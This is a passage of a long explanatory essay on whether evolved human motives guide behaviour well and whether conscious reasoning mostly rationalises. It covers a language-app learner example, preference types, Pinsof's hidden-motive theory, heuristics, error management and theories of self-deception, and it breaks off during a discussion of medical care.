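# Can evolved human cognition be trusted to pursue our goals, and is explicit reasoning mostly rationalisation?

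## The three claims and the terms they need

People often say they want one thing but consistently do another, as when they intend to save money but spend it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about what such gaps show about evolved motives and explicit reasoning. Evolved motives are drives and feelings, such as hunger, fear or concern for status, that natural selection shaped because acting on them helped our ancestors reproduce. Explicit reasoning is conscious thinking, in words or steps, that a person can report. Some writers hold that evolved motives guide behaviour well and that explicit reasoning mostly supplies presentable excuses for it. Others favour the goals people endorse when they think carefully, and still others doubt that motives and reasoning can be separated so clearly.

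### One learner, three readings

Someone announces that they want to speak Chinese. They download a game-like language app, enjoy the lessons and grow proud of their streak, the number of days in a row they have used the app. Their friends are impressed. Two years later, the learner still cannot hold a conversation.

The case builds on a question chrislakin asked on the forum LessWrong about why a person with that ambition would download Duolingo, a popular app of this kind. Long streaks, at least, are common. Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's chief executive, estimated in the Acquired podcast episode *Why Duolingo Worked* that eight million daily users had not missed a day in over a year.

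Ten minutes a day for two years comes to about 120 hours. The U.S. Department of State, which teaches languages to its diplomats, lists Mandarin at 2,200 class hours over 88 weeks, which would take 36 years at ten minutes a day. Diplomats need more than small talk, but the gap is wide even if a learner needs far fewer hours. This doesn't make the app useless. An article republished by the Association for Psychological Science described a company study in which 225 users learning Spanish or French matched university students in reading and listening in half the time. However, those languages are easier for English speakers, and neither skill is conversation.

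The learner may have wanted exactly what they said they wanted, but chosen a poor way to pursue it. People often do this, because nothing in the mind automatically checks whether a pleasant activity is also effective. Anna Salamon, whom chrislakin quotes, attributes much of ordinary behaviour to habit, impulse and convenience.

The learner may instead have wanted some fun in the evening, a little praise, and the standing of a person who is learning Chinese, and got all of it from ten minutes a day. This is chrislakin's own guess: such people are "optimizing for other things". A hidden motive is one that guides a person's behaviour while they sincerely report a different one. The wish for praise is a hidden motive if it guides the learner's behaviour while they sincerely say their aim is to learn the language.

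Or the learner had no settled goal. "I want to speak Chinese" was a true report of a pleasant thought, and opening the app was what felt natural on the sofa at nine o'clock. The learner would have named the language as the goal if asked at a dinner party, but the game if asked on the sofa. Both answers would have been honest, and neither would have been the learner's real, underlying goal.

The Verge's interview *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn wants you addicted to learning* (2024) contains a small piece of evidence, though it may not settle the matter. When Duolingo asked users what would improve the app, they used to ask for conversation practice with a real person. They said they would use it and pay for it, but when asked whether they would like to do it right then, von Ahn said, they invariably answered "No, no, not right now." He concludes that 80 to 90 percent of language learners do not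 want to talk to another human, whatever they tell the company.

The story doesn't fully support that conclusion. Von Ahn also says that learners are shy about speaking a language badly to a stranger, and a shy person may still want very much to speak Chinese. "Not right now" is also a reasonable reply to an unexpected video call. And von Ahn was explaining why the company had never hired human teachers, so this interpretation was convenient. The refusals show that people can state a wish and then fail to act on it at the first opportunity, but they fit all three readings.

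A better test would be to show the learner the State Department's figure. Someone with a real goal and a bad plan should be dismayed, and should change the plan or give up the goal. Someone who uses the app for the streak and the praise should shrug or be annoyed, then open it again that evening. If the learner had no settled goal, the reaction should depend a lot on who shows the figure and how.

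### Stated, revealed and endorsed preferences

The word "want" is doing too many jobs here, and three narrower terms help.

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose. The learner's is to speak Chinese.

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from a person's choices. The learner chose the app over a tutor on some seven hundred evenings. This shows that the learner preferred ten minutes of the app to an hour with a tutor, at those prices and with that much energy left in the day. It does not show that the learner prefers playing a game to speaking Chinese, because nobody offered that choice. Someone also designed the options, so a different app might have revealed a different preference in the same person. In Masters of Scale's *Duolingo's battle for learning in an AI world*, von Ahn said that learning need not be fun if something else, such as visible results,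 keeps people motivated, and that Duolingo had chosen "mainly fun".

An endorsed preference is what a person wants to want, or would still want after informed reflection. It can differ from both the stated and the revealed preference. Von Ahn told The Verge that an English speaker needs about 2,000 hours to become fairly good at Chinese and 300 to 400 to get as far in Spanish. After learning this, someone studying Chinese might decide that they had always mainly wanted to talk with people in another language, and that Spanish would do. Their stated preference was Chinese, their revealed preference was the game, and their endorsed preference would be Spanish. Another learner might reflect just as carefully and endorse the game.

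### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about cases like this one tend to lean on three claims at once.

- The tuning claim is that evolved motives are roughly well fitted to the environments that shaped them. The ancestral environment of a motive means the conditions under which selection favoured it, and these differ from one motive to another.
- The rationalising claim is that explicit reasoning mainly produces justifications and seldom sets the course of action. Rationalisation, in this sense, is producing, after a choice, beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable, and often coming to hold them.
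- The deference claim is that, by default, people should trust their evolved motives over their explicit plans and stated goals.

The tuning and rationalising claims describe how people are, while the deference claim is advice. The three often appear together, and someone who holds one may feel committed to the rest, but each can be true while the others are false.

Someone can accept either the tuning claim or the rationalising claim without the other. A doctor may think that a taste for sugar suited people who were often short of calories, and that patients who write out a meal plan eat differently because of it. This doctor accepts the tuning claim and rejects the rationalising claim. A colleague may do the reverse, thinking that meal plans make no real difference to what patients eat and that human appetites are crude and never matched any diet very well.

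Tuning and deference are also separate claims. The same doctor can think that evolution tuned appetite well and still not tell patients to eat whatever they crave, because shops now sell so much sugar. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) are two founders of evolutionary psychology, which studies mental mechanisms as products of natural selection. They hold that the behaviour our evolved programs generate would on average have promoted reproduction in ancestral environments, but that there is "no guarantee that it will be so now". Conversely, a patient who thinks appetite was never well tuned might still defer to it, eating when hungry and stopping when full, because the five diets they tried worked worse, each ending in weight gain.

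Someone can accept the rationalising claim or deference without accepting the other. Suppose a gambler notices that every reason for staying at the table comes to mind just after the urge to stay. The gambler accepts the rationalising claim, at least about gambling, but hands the wallet to a friend, which is the opposite of deference. Suppose also that a woman feels uneasy about a driver offering her a ride, and knows she could talk herself out of the feeling and get into the car. She trusts her fear because she believes that reasoning does determine what she does, and might lead her to choose badly.

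Her case shows a tension between the two claims. If explicit reasoning never guided what anyone did, advice would be pointless, including the advice to trust one's feelings. So the deference claim can be useful advice only if the rationalising claim is limited to "seldom".

### What a motive is for and what a person is after

Moving from description to advice often involves confusing the function of a motive with the goal of the person who has it. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, set out biologists' distinction between ultimate and proximate explanations. An ultimate explanation identifies the problem a feature solved for ancestors, and so why it spread. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism and how it runs. They borrow an example from the vision scientist David Marr, in which a cash register adds prices because addition fits the rules of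 buying and selling. We can add that the register helps the shop get paid without having that as a goal.

Hunger works in a similar way. Its function is to keep an animal fed and so help it leave descendants, but a hungry person wants food. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives an example in which evolution supplied the hunger drive and the author worked out how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Descendants were not part of the plan. *Adaptation Executors*, a page on LessWrong, argues that if taste buds pursued reproductive success, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients should start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Instead, they keep their old preference.

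Contraception is the plainer case, because people use it to keep the pleasure of sex while deliberately preventing reproduction. In a passage from *The Moral Animal* quoted by Econlib (2010), Robert Wright explains that selection got people to reproduce mainly through a love of sex, followed by a love of the children who arrived nine months later. Until there was reliable contraception, reproduction did not have to depend mainly on an overwhelming conscious desire for children. Tooby and Cosmides add that large numbers of men pay for sex that they hope will produce no child, yet sperm banks have to pay their donors, which is hard to explain if men are aiming at offspring. Across wealthy nations, people who could afford more children choose to have fewer. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that organisms are "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers", where fitness means success in passing on one's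 genes. People carry out the routines that worked for their ancestors, whether or not those routines still increase fitness.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a historical explanation for why selection did not build the aim in directly. Long before any animal could plan far ahead, brains ran on rewards that happened to go along with reproduction, such as the taste of fat. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get more of these rewards. Replacing them with a single aim would have meant rebuilding the whole system, and selection works by small changes. The replacement would also have required knowledge that nobody had, since the idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old.

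"Fitness-maximiser" is often a fair shorthand for biologists, because an animal in its usual surroundings behaves much as if it were trying to leave descendants. The shorthand fails when surroundings change, and people's surroundings have changed a great deal.

The Chinese learner may be pursuing praise, which would be a hidden motive that one could look for evidence of. People enjoy praise because concern for status evolved when high standing helped their ancestors find mates and allies. Given the distinction, this doesn't show that the learner is really pursuing mates and allies, because the reproductive payoff need not be anybody's goal, hidden or otherwise.

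### What it takes to get from description to advice

Even if the tuning claim and the rationalising claim are both true, it does not follow that the learner should trust the pull of the app over the plan to speak Chinese. That conclusion needs at least four more premises.

One assumption is that present conditions resemble the ancestral environment in the ways that matter to the motive. Where they don't, there may be a mismatch, meaning that a motive that once worked now works badly. Tooby and Cosmides describe ancestral social life as bands of typically 50 to 150 people, many of them close relatives. Praise in such a band came from people whose good opinion had consequences, whereas praise from an app takes its maker almost no effort or money and commits nobody to anything.

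The argument also needs the premise that the learner wants, or would benefit from, what the motive tends to secure. Because function and goal can differ, even a perfectly tuned motive could serve an end the learner does not care about.

The rationalising claim is about how often explicit reasoning guides what people do, not how well it guides them when it does. Even if people follow a considered plan only one time in twenty, that may be the occasion that matters.

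Finally, the learner has to know which impulses are evolved motives, and which to obey when they conflict. A wish to impress people makes the learner want to order dinner in Chinese, but a fear of embarrassment makes them want to avoid it. The learner can't decide between the two just by following the advice to "trust your evolved motives".

Evolved motives are hard to recognise, partly because a popular distinction between two kinds of thinking can make every quick response look evolved. Psychologists often sort mental processes into System 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) paired these labels with two standards of rationality. As *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans, 2001) summarises the view, the main function of System 2 has to do with normative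 rationality, roughly reasoning and choosing as one ought to, and not with evolutionary rationality, roughly doing what serves reproduction. But quick responses can also be learned. A fluent reader cannot look at a word without reading it, though our ancestors were not selected for reading. Driving a familiar route is fast too, and so is the learner's habit of opening the app at nine o'clock, after two years of practice. That habit may well draw on something old, such as a liking for praise. Cosmides and Tooby count "evolved or learned" among the false choices that psychology inherited, because learning and the capacity to reason both depend on evolved machinery. We therefore can't infer from a response's speed where it came from or whether to trust it.

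## The case for trusting evolved motives

The learner has wasted two years if the goal was to learn Chinese, but has done well for ten minutes a day if the goal was a pleasant evening and some admiration. David Pinsof thinks most apparent human foolishness is like this. He argues that people look foolish when we judge them by ideals they profess but do not pursue, and shrewd when we judge them by what they are really after.

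### Savvy animals

Pinsof has a doctorate in psychology from UCLA and helped create the party game Cards Against Humanity. He makes the argument in *A Big Misunderstanding*, an essay in his newsletter, *Everything Is Bullshit*. Dan Williams, who disputes the argument, summarises it in *We Are Confused, Maladapted Apes Who Need Enlightenment*.

Pinsof argues from evolution that an animal that has survived and reproduced in a hostile environment for millions of years is "a rational animal." Even the well-known biases have uses. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks, helps people persuade others and protect their own reputations. Overconfidence helps them win friends.

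Pinsof thinks people pursue status, reputation, power, sex and resources, and do so intelligently. They would be doing a poor job if they were trying to find objective truth, do impartial justice and help others as effectively as possible, but he regards those aims as public relations. He adds that intellectuals overlook this partly out of self-interest, because people who sell understanding would like the world's problems to be misunderstandings.

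Pinsof lists things that people can want, and reproductive success is not among them, so he does not confuse a motive's function with a person's goal. His evolutionary argument is weaker. Surviving for millions of years shows that a species is competent at something, but not that a particular person is good at getting status or that their motives balance status and sleep sensibly.

Pinsof treats happiness, which many people would name as their main goal, in the same way. In essays summarised in OSV's *why everything is bullshit*, he proposes a test of whether people want something, which is whether they learn how to get it and take it when it is available. People fail this test with happiness. They read more bad news than good, keep friends who annoy them, and seldom savour pleasant moments, though they know that doing so would make them happier. He also asks why anyone would need self-control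 to put up with being happy if happiness were the long-term goal.

In his own explanation, the brain produces happiness when things go better than expected. People chase whatever made them happy before, and the pleasure fades as the reward becomes predictable. In another essay, excerpted in Reletter's *Everything Is Bullshit*, he imagines a hunter-gatherer who has just climbed to the top of the hierarchy. Envious rivals surround this person, so anyone who sat back satisfied in that position would probably soon lose it.

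This argument depends mostly on its test, which defines wanting by what people do, so a stated goal that someone never manages to pursue cannot count as a want. A smoker who has failed to quit five times has not learned how to quit, and so by this test does not want to. Many such smokers would disagree, and Pinsof would need evidence beyond the definition to show that they are wrong.

Pinsof's conclusion is bleak: if the world's problems come from conflicting incentives, enlightening people will not solve them. He does not offer this as advice, but it suggests that people may do better to trust the motives they act on than the goals they announce. Suppose the learner takes the announced goal seriously, drops the app and spends every evening with a tutor. They give up the fun, and after several years they have a language that they never much wanted. If Pinsof is right, the learner tried to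 carry out a goal that served only to make them look good to others, and would have done better to go on trusting the motives that kept them opening the app.

### Logic as the wrong yardstick

Decades of experiments in which people fail at elementary logic challenge the claim that they are this competent. The best known is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or just A, and typically fewer than a quarter get it right.

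Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards stand for four people in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking cola, one is 25 and one is 16. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, though the logic is the same.

Cosmides and Tooby take this as evidence that the mind contains a specialised procedure for catching cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Anyone who trades favours needs to do this. In *Better than Rational* (1994), they argue more generally that specialised procedures can exploit facts that hold in only one kind of situation, while the rules of logic and probability cannot because they apply to every subject. For example, a child with built-in assumptions about how languages work can learn grammar from patchy, untidy speech, where a reasoner without those assumptions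 would face far too many possibilities. They conclude that evolved procedures often do better than general-purpose rational methods on the problems they evolved to solve, so judging people's reasoning by the rules of logic and probability underrates it.

Psychologists dispute how far the selection task supports this. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) found that people also did well with rules unrelated to cheating when the wording made it easy to think of a case that would break the rule. The bar version may be easy for the same reason, rather than because people are good at spotting cheats. How reasoning should be judged also depends on what someone needs to know. A patient wondering what a positive test result means has a question about probability, which skill at spotting cheats will not answer.

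### Simple rules in the right places

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also defends quick judgment, but his case does not depend on a cheat detector. He calls a decision rule ecologically rational when it fits the structure of the environment it is used in, so the same rule can be excellent in one environment and poor in another.

One such rule is take-the-best. Someone using it to judge which of two German cities has more people starts with the most reliable cue they know, perhaps whether either city is the national capital. If one is, they choose it and stop. Otherwise they move to the next cue, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league, and continue until a cue separates the two. They never add up the evidence, so one good cue outweighs any number of weaker cues on the other side.

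Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues. They used 20 real data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates and house prices. When both methods were tested on the same data they had been fitted to, regression was slightly more accurate, with 77 percent correct against 75. When they were fitted to half of the data and tested on the other half, take-the-best got 71 percent right and regression 68. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for regression.

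Regression's accuracy fell more because its weights partly reflected chance patterns in the half of the data used to fit them, a problem called overfitting. Take-the-best is too simple to pick up many of those patterns.

A three-point lead is modest, though, and plain regression is not a very demanding benchmark. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) found that the best predictions usually came from models between the two extremes, which gave some cues less weight without ignoring them. Take-the-best is also very different from an evolved motive, because people have to learn which cues are reliable. They don't inherit knowledge about German football, for example. The comparison shows that a judgment can be accurate even if it ignores most of the evidence. This answers one general objection to gut reactions, but it doesn't show which of them deserve trust.

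### Deep rationality and its replication record

In *Deep Rationality* (2009), Douglas Kenrick, Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues argued that loss aversion, which economists often treat as a flaw in human choice, would have been sensible for ancestors who lived close to starvation. People are loss averse when they mind losing $100 more than they enjoy gaining $100. For those ancestors, losing a week's food could be fatal, while an extra week's food was merely welcome. The researchers also proposed that people's preferences shift with whichever motive is active, such as staying safe, finding a mate or caring for relatives.

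If loss aversion serves evolved motives, it should change when the motive changes. Norman Li, Kenrick, Griskevicius and Steven Neuberg (2012) tested this by putting people in a romantic or a fearful frame of mind and measuring how they weighed gains against losses. Thoughts of mating erased loss aversion in men but not in women. Thoughts of danger made both sexes more averse to losses.

The romantic half of this has not held up. David Shanks and colleagues (2015) pooled the published studies of romantic cues and found strong signs that researchers had left failures unpublished, or had tried different analyses until one worked. They then ran eight studies with more than 1,600 participants, and none reproduced the reported effects on spending, risk-taking and loss aversion. Perhaps a picture of an attractive stranger is too weak to arouse a mating motive, in which case the broader idea could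 survive. For now, it has lost much of its experimental support.

### How often should an alarm be wrong?

Error management theory rests on arithmetic rather than experiments of this kind, and it gives people a much better reason to trust at least some of their feelings. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle apply it to judgments ranging from when an approaching object will hit to how one's social future will turn out. Under uncertainty, people can react to something that isn't there or miss something that is. If one of these errors did much more harm than the other over evolutionary history, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle when it applies to defences such as fear and pain, because people put up with a detector that goes off over burnt toast in order to have one that never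 misses a fire.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Let *p* be the probability that a predator made it, *C* what the animal loses by fleeing, and *H* the harm it suffers if it stays and a predator is there. Assume for now that fleeing always works.

- Fleeing costs *C*, whether or not there is a predator.
- Staying costs *H* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which comes to *pH* on average.

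Fleeing is the better choice when *C* is less than *pH*, or in other words when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

If fleeing burns 200 calories and an attack does damage equivalent to 20,000, fleeing is worthwhile once the chance of a predator reaches 200/20,000, or 1 percent. At that threshold, wind causes 99 of every 100 rustles. Running from all 100 burns 20,000 calories, which equals the damage from one attack. A well-designed animal will therefore accept up to 99 false alarms for each real threat. Overall, it should have fewer than 99, because it will also run from rustles that are much more likely to be predators. If fleeing works only half the time, its benefit halves and the threshold doubles to 2 percent.

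The same calculation can favour optimism. When an attempt has little downside and success is valuable, it is worth trying even if one usually fails. Asking someone out may be worthwhile with a one-in-fifty chance of success, if the embarrassment of a refusal passes quickly.

A woman who feels uneasy about a driver offering her a ride can be right to refuse even if she believes he is almost certainly harmless. If she talks herself out of her fear because he is probably harmless, she ignores how bad the harm could be. Counting how often a feeling is mistaken is therefore a bad way to decide whether to trust it.

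However, she could also reach the same answer by reasoning if she included the costs. The feeling is more useful when she has no time to work things out or can't quantify the danger. It loses this advantage if the costs have changed since it evolved, because its threshold would then be too high or too low.

### Failures that may be successes

Pinsof makes a similar argument about charity. Someone who gives $50 to sponsor a friend's run, without asking what the charity achieves, has done badly if the aim was to help as many people as possible, but has succeeded at once if it was to look generous to the friend. Pinsof says the same of activism that achieves little, which lets people gain a noble reputation with relatively little sacrifice. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson make a related case about charity in one chapter of *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), their book on hidden motives.

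Pinsof answers the apparent counterexample of anonymous giving by saying that people do it "to get credit for not caring about getting credit", in a passage quoted in Assistant Village Idiot's *The Evolution of Social Paradoxes* (2026). He thinks many such paradoxes are attempts to signal a trait while concealing the signal from everyone involved, including the sender. Exposure ruins the signal, as when someone caught trying to look humble looks vain. According to OSV's summary, this is why status games keep collapsing and returning in the opposite form. The need for concealment would also explain why people are unaware of their own hidden motives, since a donor who sincerely believes in the cause has no conscious status motive to reveal.

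Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2023), in *Strange Bedfellows*, argue that political opinions come from alliances, not, as many people assume, from abstract values such as equality, tolerance or respect for authority. People choose political allies and then defend them with whatever moral principles help. The principles they use often conflict, but this flexibility helps partisans keep allies, because someone who backs you only when the principles favour you is of little use in a dispute.

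### A motive for every occasion

The obvious worry is that if some motive fits whatever a person does, nothing they do can count against the account. A wish for credit can explain giving in secret as well as in public. A learner who keeps up the streak can be said to want praise, and one who deletes the app to want to be seen as above such things. The alarm rule has the same problem. However often someone panics over nothing, some ratio of *H* to *C* would make the panic good design, and nobody measured *H* or *C* in the ancestral environment.

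Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a version of this complaint about evolutionary biology in 1979. They wrote that they would not object so strongly to explaining traits as adaptations if invoking such an explanation could "lead in principle to its rejection for want of evidence". Gould called these explanations just-so stories, after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. The complaint is still common. *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that asked 111 academics whether they agreed that the field's theories are unfalsifiable. Their average agreement was 2.89 on a five-point scale, close to the midpoint.

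Costello and colleagues reply that a hypothesis is falsifiable if it entails concrete predictions that researchers could feasibly contradict, and if it could not be true when those predictions fail. They list three evolutionary hypotheses that they consider refuted:

- that women's preferences in men shift around ovulation, towards signs of good genes;
- that male homosexuality evolved because gay men put extra effort into helping their relatives;
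- that men deprived of mates turn to rape.

If the ovulation hypothesis is right, women's tastes in men should change over the menstrual cycle. Benedict Jones and colleagues (2018) tested 584 women repeatedly and found no compelling evidence that their liking for masculine faces changed with their hormone levels.

Other hypotheses have passed tests that they could have failed. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that whichever sex invests more in offspring will be choosier about mates. In most species that is the female, but in Mormon crickets and some pipefish and seahorses the male invests more. Costello and colleagues report that the males of these species are the choosier sex, as Trivers's theory predicts. If they were not, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

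But researchers do not always give up a hypothesis when a prediction fails. Costello and colleagues describe an early prediction that calling a rival promiscuous would put off potential mates in every context. Later work found that the rumour makes a woman's rival less attractive to men who want a long-term partner, but can make her more attractive to men who want a short-term one. Researchers amended the hypothesis and kept the theory. Costello and colleagues call this progress because the amended version is more precise. A sceptic may object that researchers changed the hypothesis to fit the results. Checking whether the new version predicts anything that nobody had already observed would settle the dispute.

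In a commentary, *Components of Evolutionary Psychology are Falsifiable*, Moore accepts that researchers can refute parts of evolutionary psychology, but argues that its framework protects its core assumptions from refutation. In their reply, *Beyond falsifiability* (2026), Costello and colleagues agree with him that falsifiability is necessary but not sufficient for a good theory, and say that evolutionary psychology has other strengths.

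This doesn't help Pinsof very much. What happened to the ovulation hypothesis shows that evolutionary psychologists can make falsifiable claims, but whether his claims about charity and status are falsifiable depends on what he is willing to predict.

### How the hidden-motive account could fail

The political version does make risky predictions. If liberals support equality only to defend their allies, their support should depend on who is at a disadvantage. The blog Exploring the Problem Space quotes Pinsof and colleagues on a study in which participants judged an insurance policy that charged more in a high-risk neighbourhood. Their opposition depended strongly on the neighbourhood's demographics. Equal opposition regardless of who lived there would have counted against the theory. Pinsof also tested the theory in his doctoral dissertation, using data from the American National Election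 Study, a long-running survey of voters. For every policy he examined, the results favoured an explanation based on alliances over explanations based on how egalitarian people are.

These results are less decisive than they look. In *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, Brandt and Cassario address the problem of separating loyalty to allies from disagreement over values. If people choose allies who already share their values, alliances will predict opinions even though the values came first. And someone who objects more to high premiums when the neighbourhood has suffered discrimination may do so because they care about past injustice, which is also a value. A cleaner test would be to follow people whose alliances change for an outside reason, such as a party striking a deal with a former enemy. Their principles should change soon afterwards if Pinsof and colleagues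 are right, and stay the same if values come first.

If people give to charity to improve their reputation, giving should fall sharply when nobody, including friends and the charity itself, can ever find out who gave. Telling donors which charities save the most lives should make little difference, unless their friends admire people who choose well. It would be strong evidence against this explanation if donors kept giving in secret and moved their money when they learned that it could do more good elsewhere.

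Pinsof could answer that secrecy was rare in ancestral bands, so people give as though someone were watching even when they know that nobody is. This may be true, but he would then have to drop the prediction about secrecy and replace it with another, for example that people give more readily, even in secret, to causes their friends praise.

The learner is easier to test. A researcher could hide the streak from the learner's friends for a month. The nine o'clock habit should weaken if the motive was praise from friends, but carry on much as before if it was the game itself. The researcher could then introduce the learner to people who are impressed only by conversation. A learner who wants admiration, and is as shrewd about getting it as Pinsof thinks, should start looking for a tutor.

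## The case that explicit reasoning mostly justifies

The learner sincerely claims to want to learn Chinese, and Pinsof's charitable donor sincerely believes in the cause. If hidden motives guide both of them, we need to explain why natural selection would produce people who explain themselves at such length and still get their own motives wrong. A popular answer compares conscious reasoning to a press secretary, who fluently defends the president's decisions but did not make them and may not know the reasons for them.

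Four theories fit this image. All hold that people produce reasons mainly for an audience, whereas the psychologist Fiery Cushman thinks rationalising can be useful to the person who does it. The four theories disagree about what the audience gets from those reasons, and so about how much a good argument can change.

### Fooling oneself to fool others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed the oldest of these theories in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Animals often deceive one another, so selection should favour those that spot deception. This in turn should favour deceivers who don't know they are deceiving, because they have no knowledge of the deception to give away.

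*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) sets out the benefits in more detail. A conscious liar has to keep both the truth and the story in mind, which takes effort and may show in the voice or face. A person who believes the story avoids this, and if it turns out to be false, others may punish them less than they would punish a liar. People who overrate themselves can also display more confidence than the facts warrant, which impresses others.

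On this view, people can deceive themselves because mental processes are partly separate. Someone can hold one attitude or memory consciously and a conflicting one unconsciously. Often people can deceive themselves without such a conflict, by avoiding the truth. For example, a man selling a car can honestly say that he knows of no fault in the gearbox if he has deliberately never checked it.

If von Hippel and Trivers are right, people should deceive themselves more when they stand to gain by persuading someone, and should persuade better as a result. An older explanation, that self-deception protects people's feelings, gives no reason to expect more of it when there is someone to persuade.

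In *Deception and self-deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested both predictions. In their main experiment, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who would play employers, that they had done well, while the other half weren't told about this. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. Since half of each group is in the top two, the estimates should have averaged 50 percent. They averaged 62.0 percent among people who expected to persuade someone and 57.8 percent among the rest.

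That difference barely reached statistical significance, and it was not significant without one very pessimistic person in the control group. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8 percent against 54.4, which makes the result easier to believe.

To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, the researchers gave each contestant a clue about their result that was right three times in four. Chance decided who got a wrong clue, so the researchers could compare people who had performed equally well but differed in confidence. Each contestant then sat opposite an employer and said one sentence, stating how likely they were to be in the top two. An extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about a third of a point. At that rate, the four to six points that contestants added to their own estimates would have raised an employer's estimate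 by only one or two points, a small effect that could still matter in a close contest.

Two other studies suggest the same thing. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017), participants watched videos of a man called Mark behaving well or badly, then wrote about him for a bonus based on how persuasive they were. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, people asked to make Mark likeable stopped watching sooner if they saw his good behaviour first. They ended up thinking better of him, and readers found their essays more convincing. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found something similar in people's beliefs about themselves. Participants who expected to persuade others overrated their own performance, and when they could look for information about it, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. Von Hippel worked on both studies,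 so it helps that Schwardmann and van der Weele got comparable results independently.

Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies lying, disputed the theory's premise in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011). He argued that people are poor lie detectors and that von Hippel and Trivers had no good reason to dismiss the evidence for this. A large review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) found that people distinguished lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If ordinary liars so rarely give themselves away, believing their own lies would give them little advantage. Defenders of the theory reply that most of these studies involve strangers with little at stake, while our ancestors had to deceive people who knew them well.

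Testing people who are better at spotting lies would help to settle this. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave some participants playing employers a three-minute lesson in lie detection, expecting them to respond more to contestants' private confidence. Instead, these employers seemed to ignore that confidence and pick out the contestants who had really done well. However, very few contestants in these sessions happened to get a wrong clue, so the researchers could hardly separate confidence from ability. We still don't know whether self-deception helps against someone who is trying hard to catch a lie.

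We also don't know whether overconfidence helps for long. The psychologist Hugo Mercier suggested to Scientific American that it may eventually backfire. None of these experiments could show that, because participants never had to deal with their audience afterwards. In a band of a hundred people, a hunter who overrates himself has to keep hunting with some of the people who heard him.

### The spokesman who was not in the room

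Robert Kurzban agrees that being wrong can be useful, but in *Two problems with "self-deception"* (2011) he doubts that there is a single self to deceive. He thinks the mind is modular, meaning it consists of many specialised processes with limited access to one another's information. In a visual illusion, for example, you can measure two lines, know that they are the same length, and still see one as longer.

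On this account, the process that handles speech and reputation is one mental module among many, and it works best with flattering, defensible information. The truth may never reach this module, so there may be no need to suppress it. Selection could favour this arrangement because ignorance is a good excuse. Someone who never opens his brother's letters can honestly say he did not know his brother needed money.

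If Kurzban is right, we would expect people to say flattering things about themselves while acting on more accurate information. We would also expect them to give confident but mistaken explanations of their own behaviour, as they do in experiments when they sincerely name causes that had no effect on them.

The Munich results count slightly against this view, because participants overrated themselves even when making private choices that affected their earnings. If some other part of the mind had a more accurate estimate, it didn't guide those choices. Kurzban could reply that estimating one's chances is the kind of task the talking module handles. He would then need to specify in advance which choices the better-informed modules control.

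The philosopher Jerry Fodor, reviewing Kurzban's book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* in the London Review of Books, rejected its arguments that a mind shaped by selection must be modular throughout and that we must therefore lack a self and be hypocrites. He may be right, but the press-secretary idea does not depend on most of this. It requires only that some motives guide behaviour without being available to the person explaining it.

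In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson apply the idea to whole institutions. Their chapter on medicine is probably the most disputed. People say they buy medical care to get well. Simler and Hanson think people also buy it to show that they care about someone, or to see that others care about them, mostly without realising it. Among our ancestors, a sick person needed allies to bring food and keep rivals away, so visible care was worth having even when the treatment did nothing.

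Simler and Hanson argue that people keep buying medical care after more of it stops helping, which they wouldn't do if they wanted only health. They rely heavily on the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran in the United States from 1974 to 1982. Researchers randomly assigned several thousand people to insurance plans, some with free care and others under which patients paid much of the cost up to a limit. People with free care used considerably more of it but were, on average, little healthier. Simler and Hanson also cite a survey of patients facing dangerous surgery. Only 8 percent would have paid $50 to learn the death rates at nearby hospitals, which is strange if they were paying for care in order to survive.

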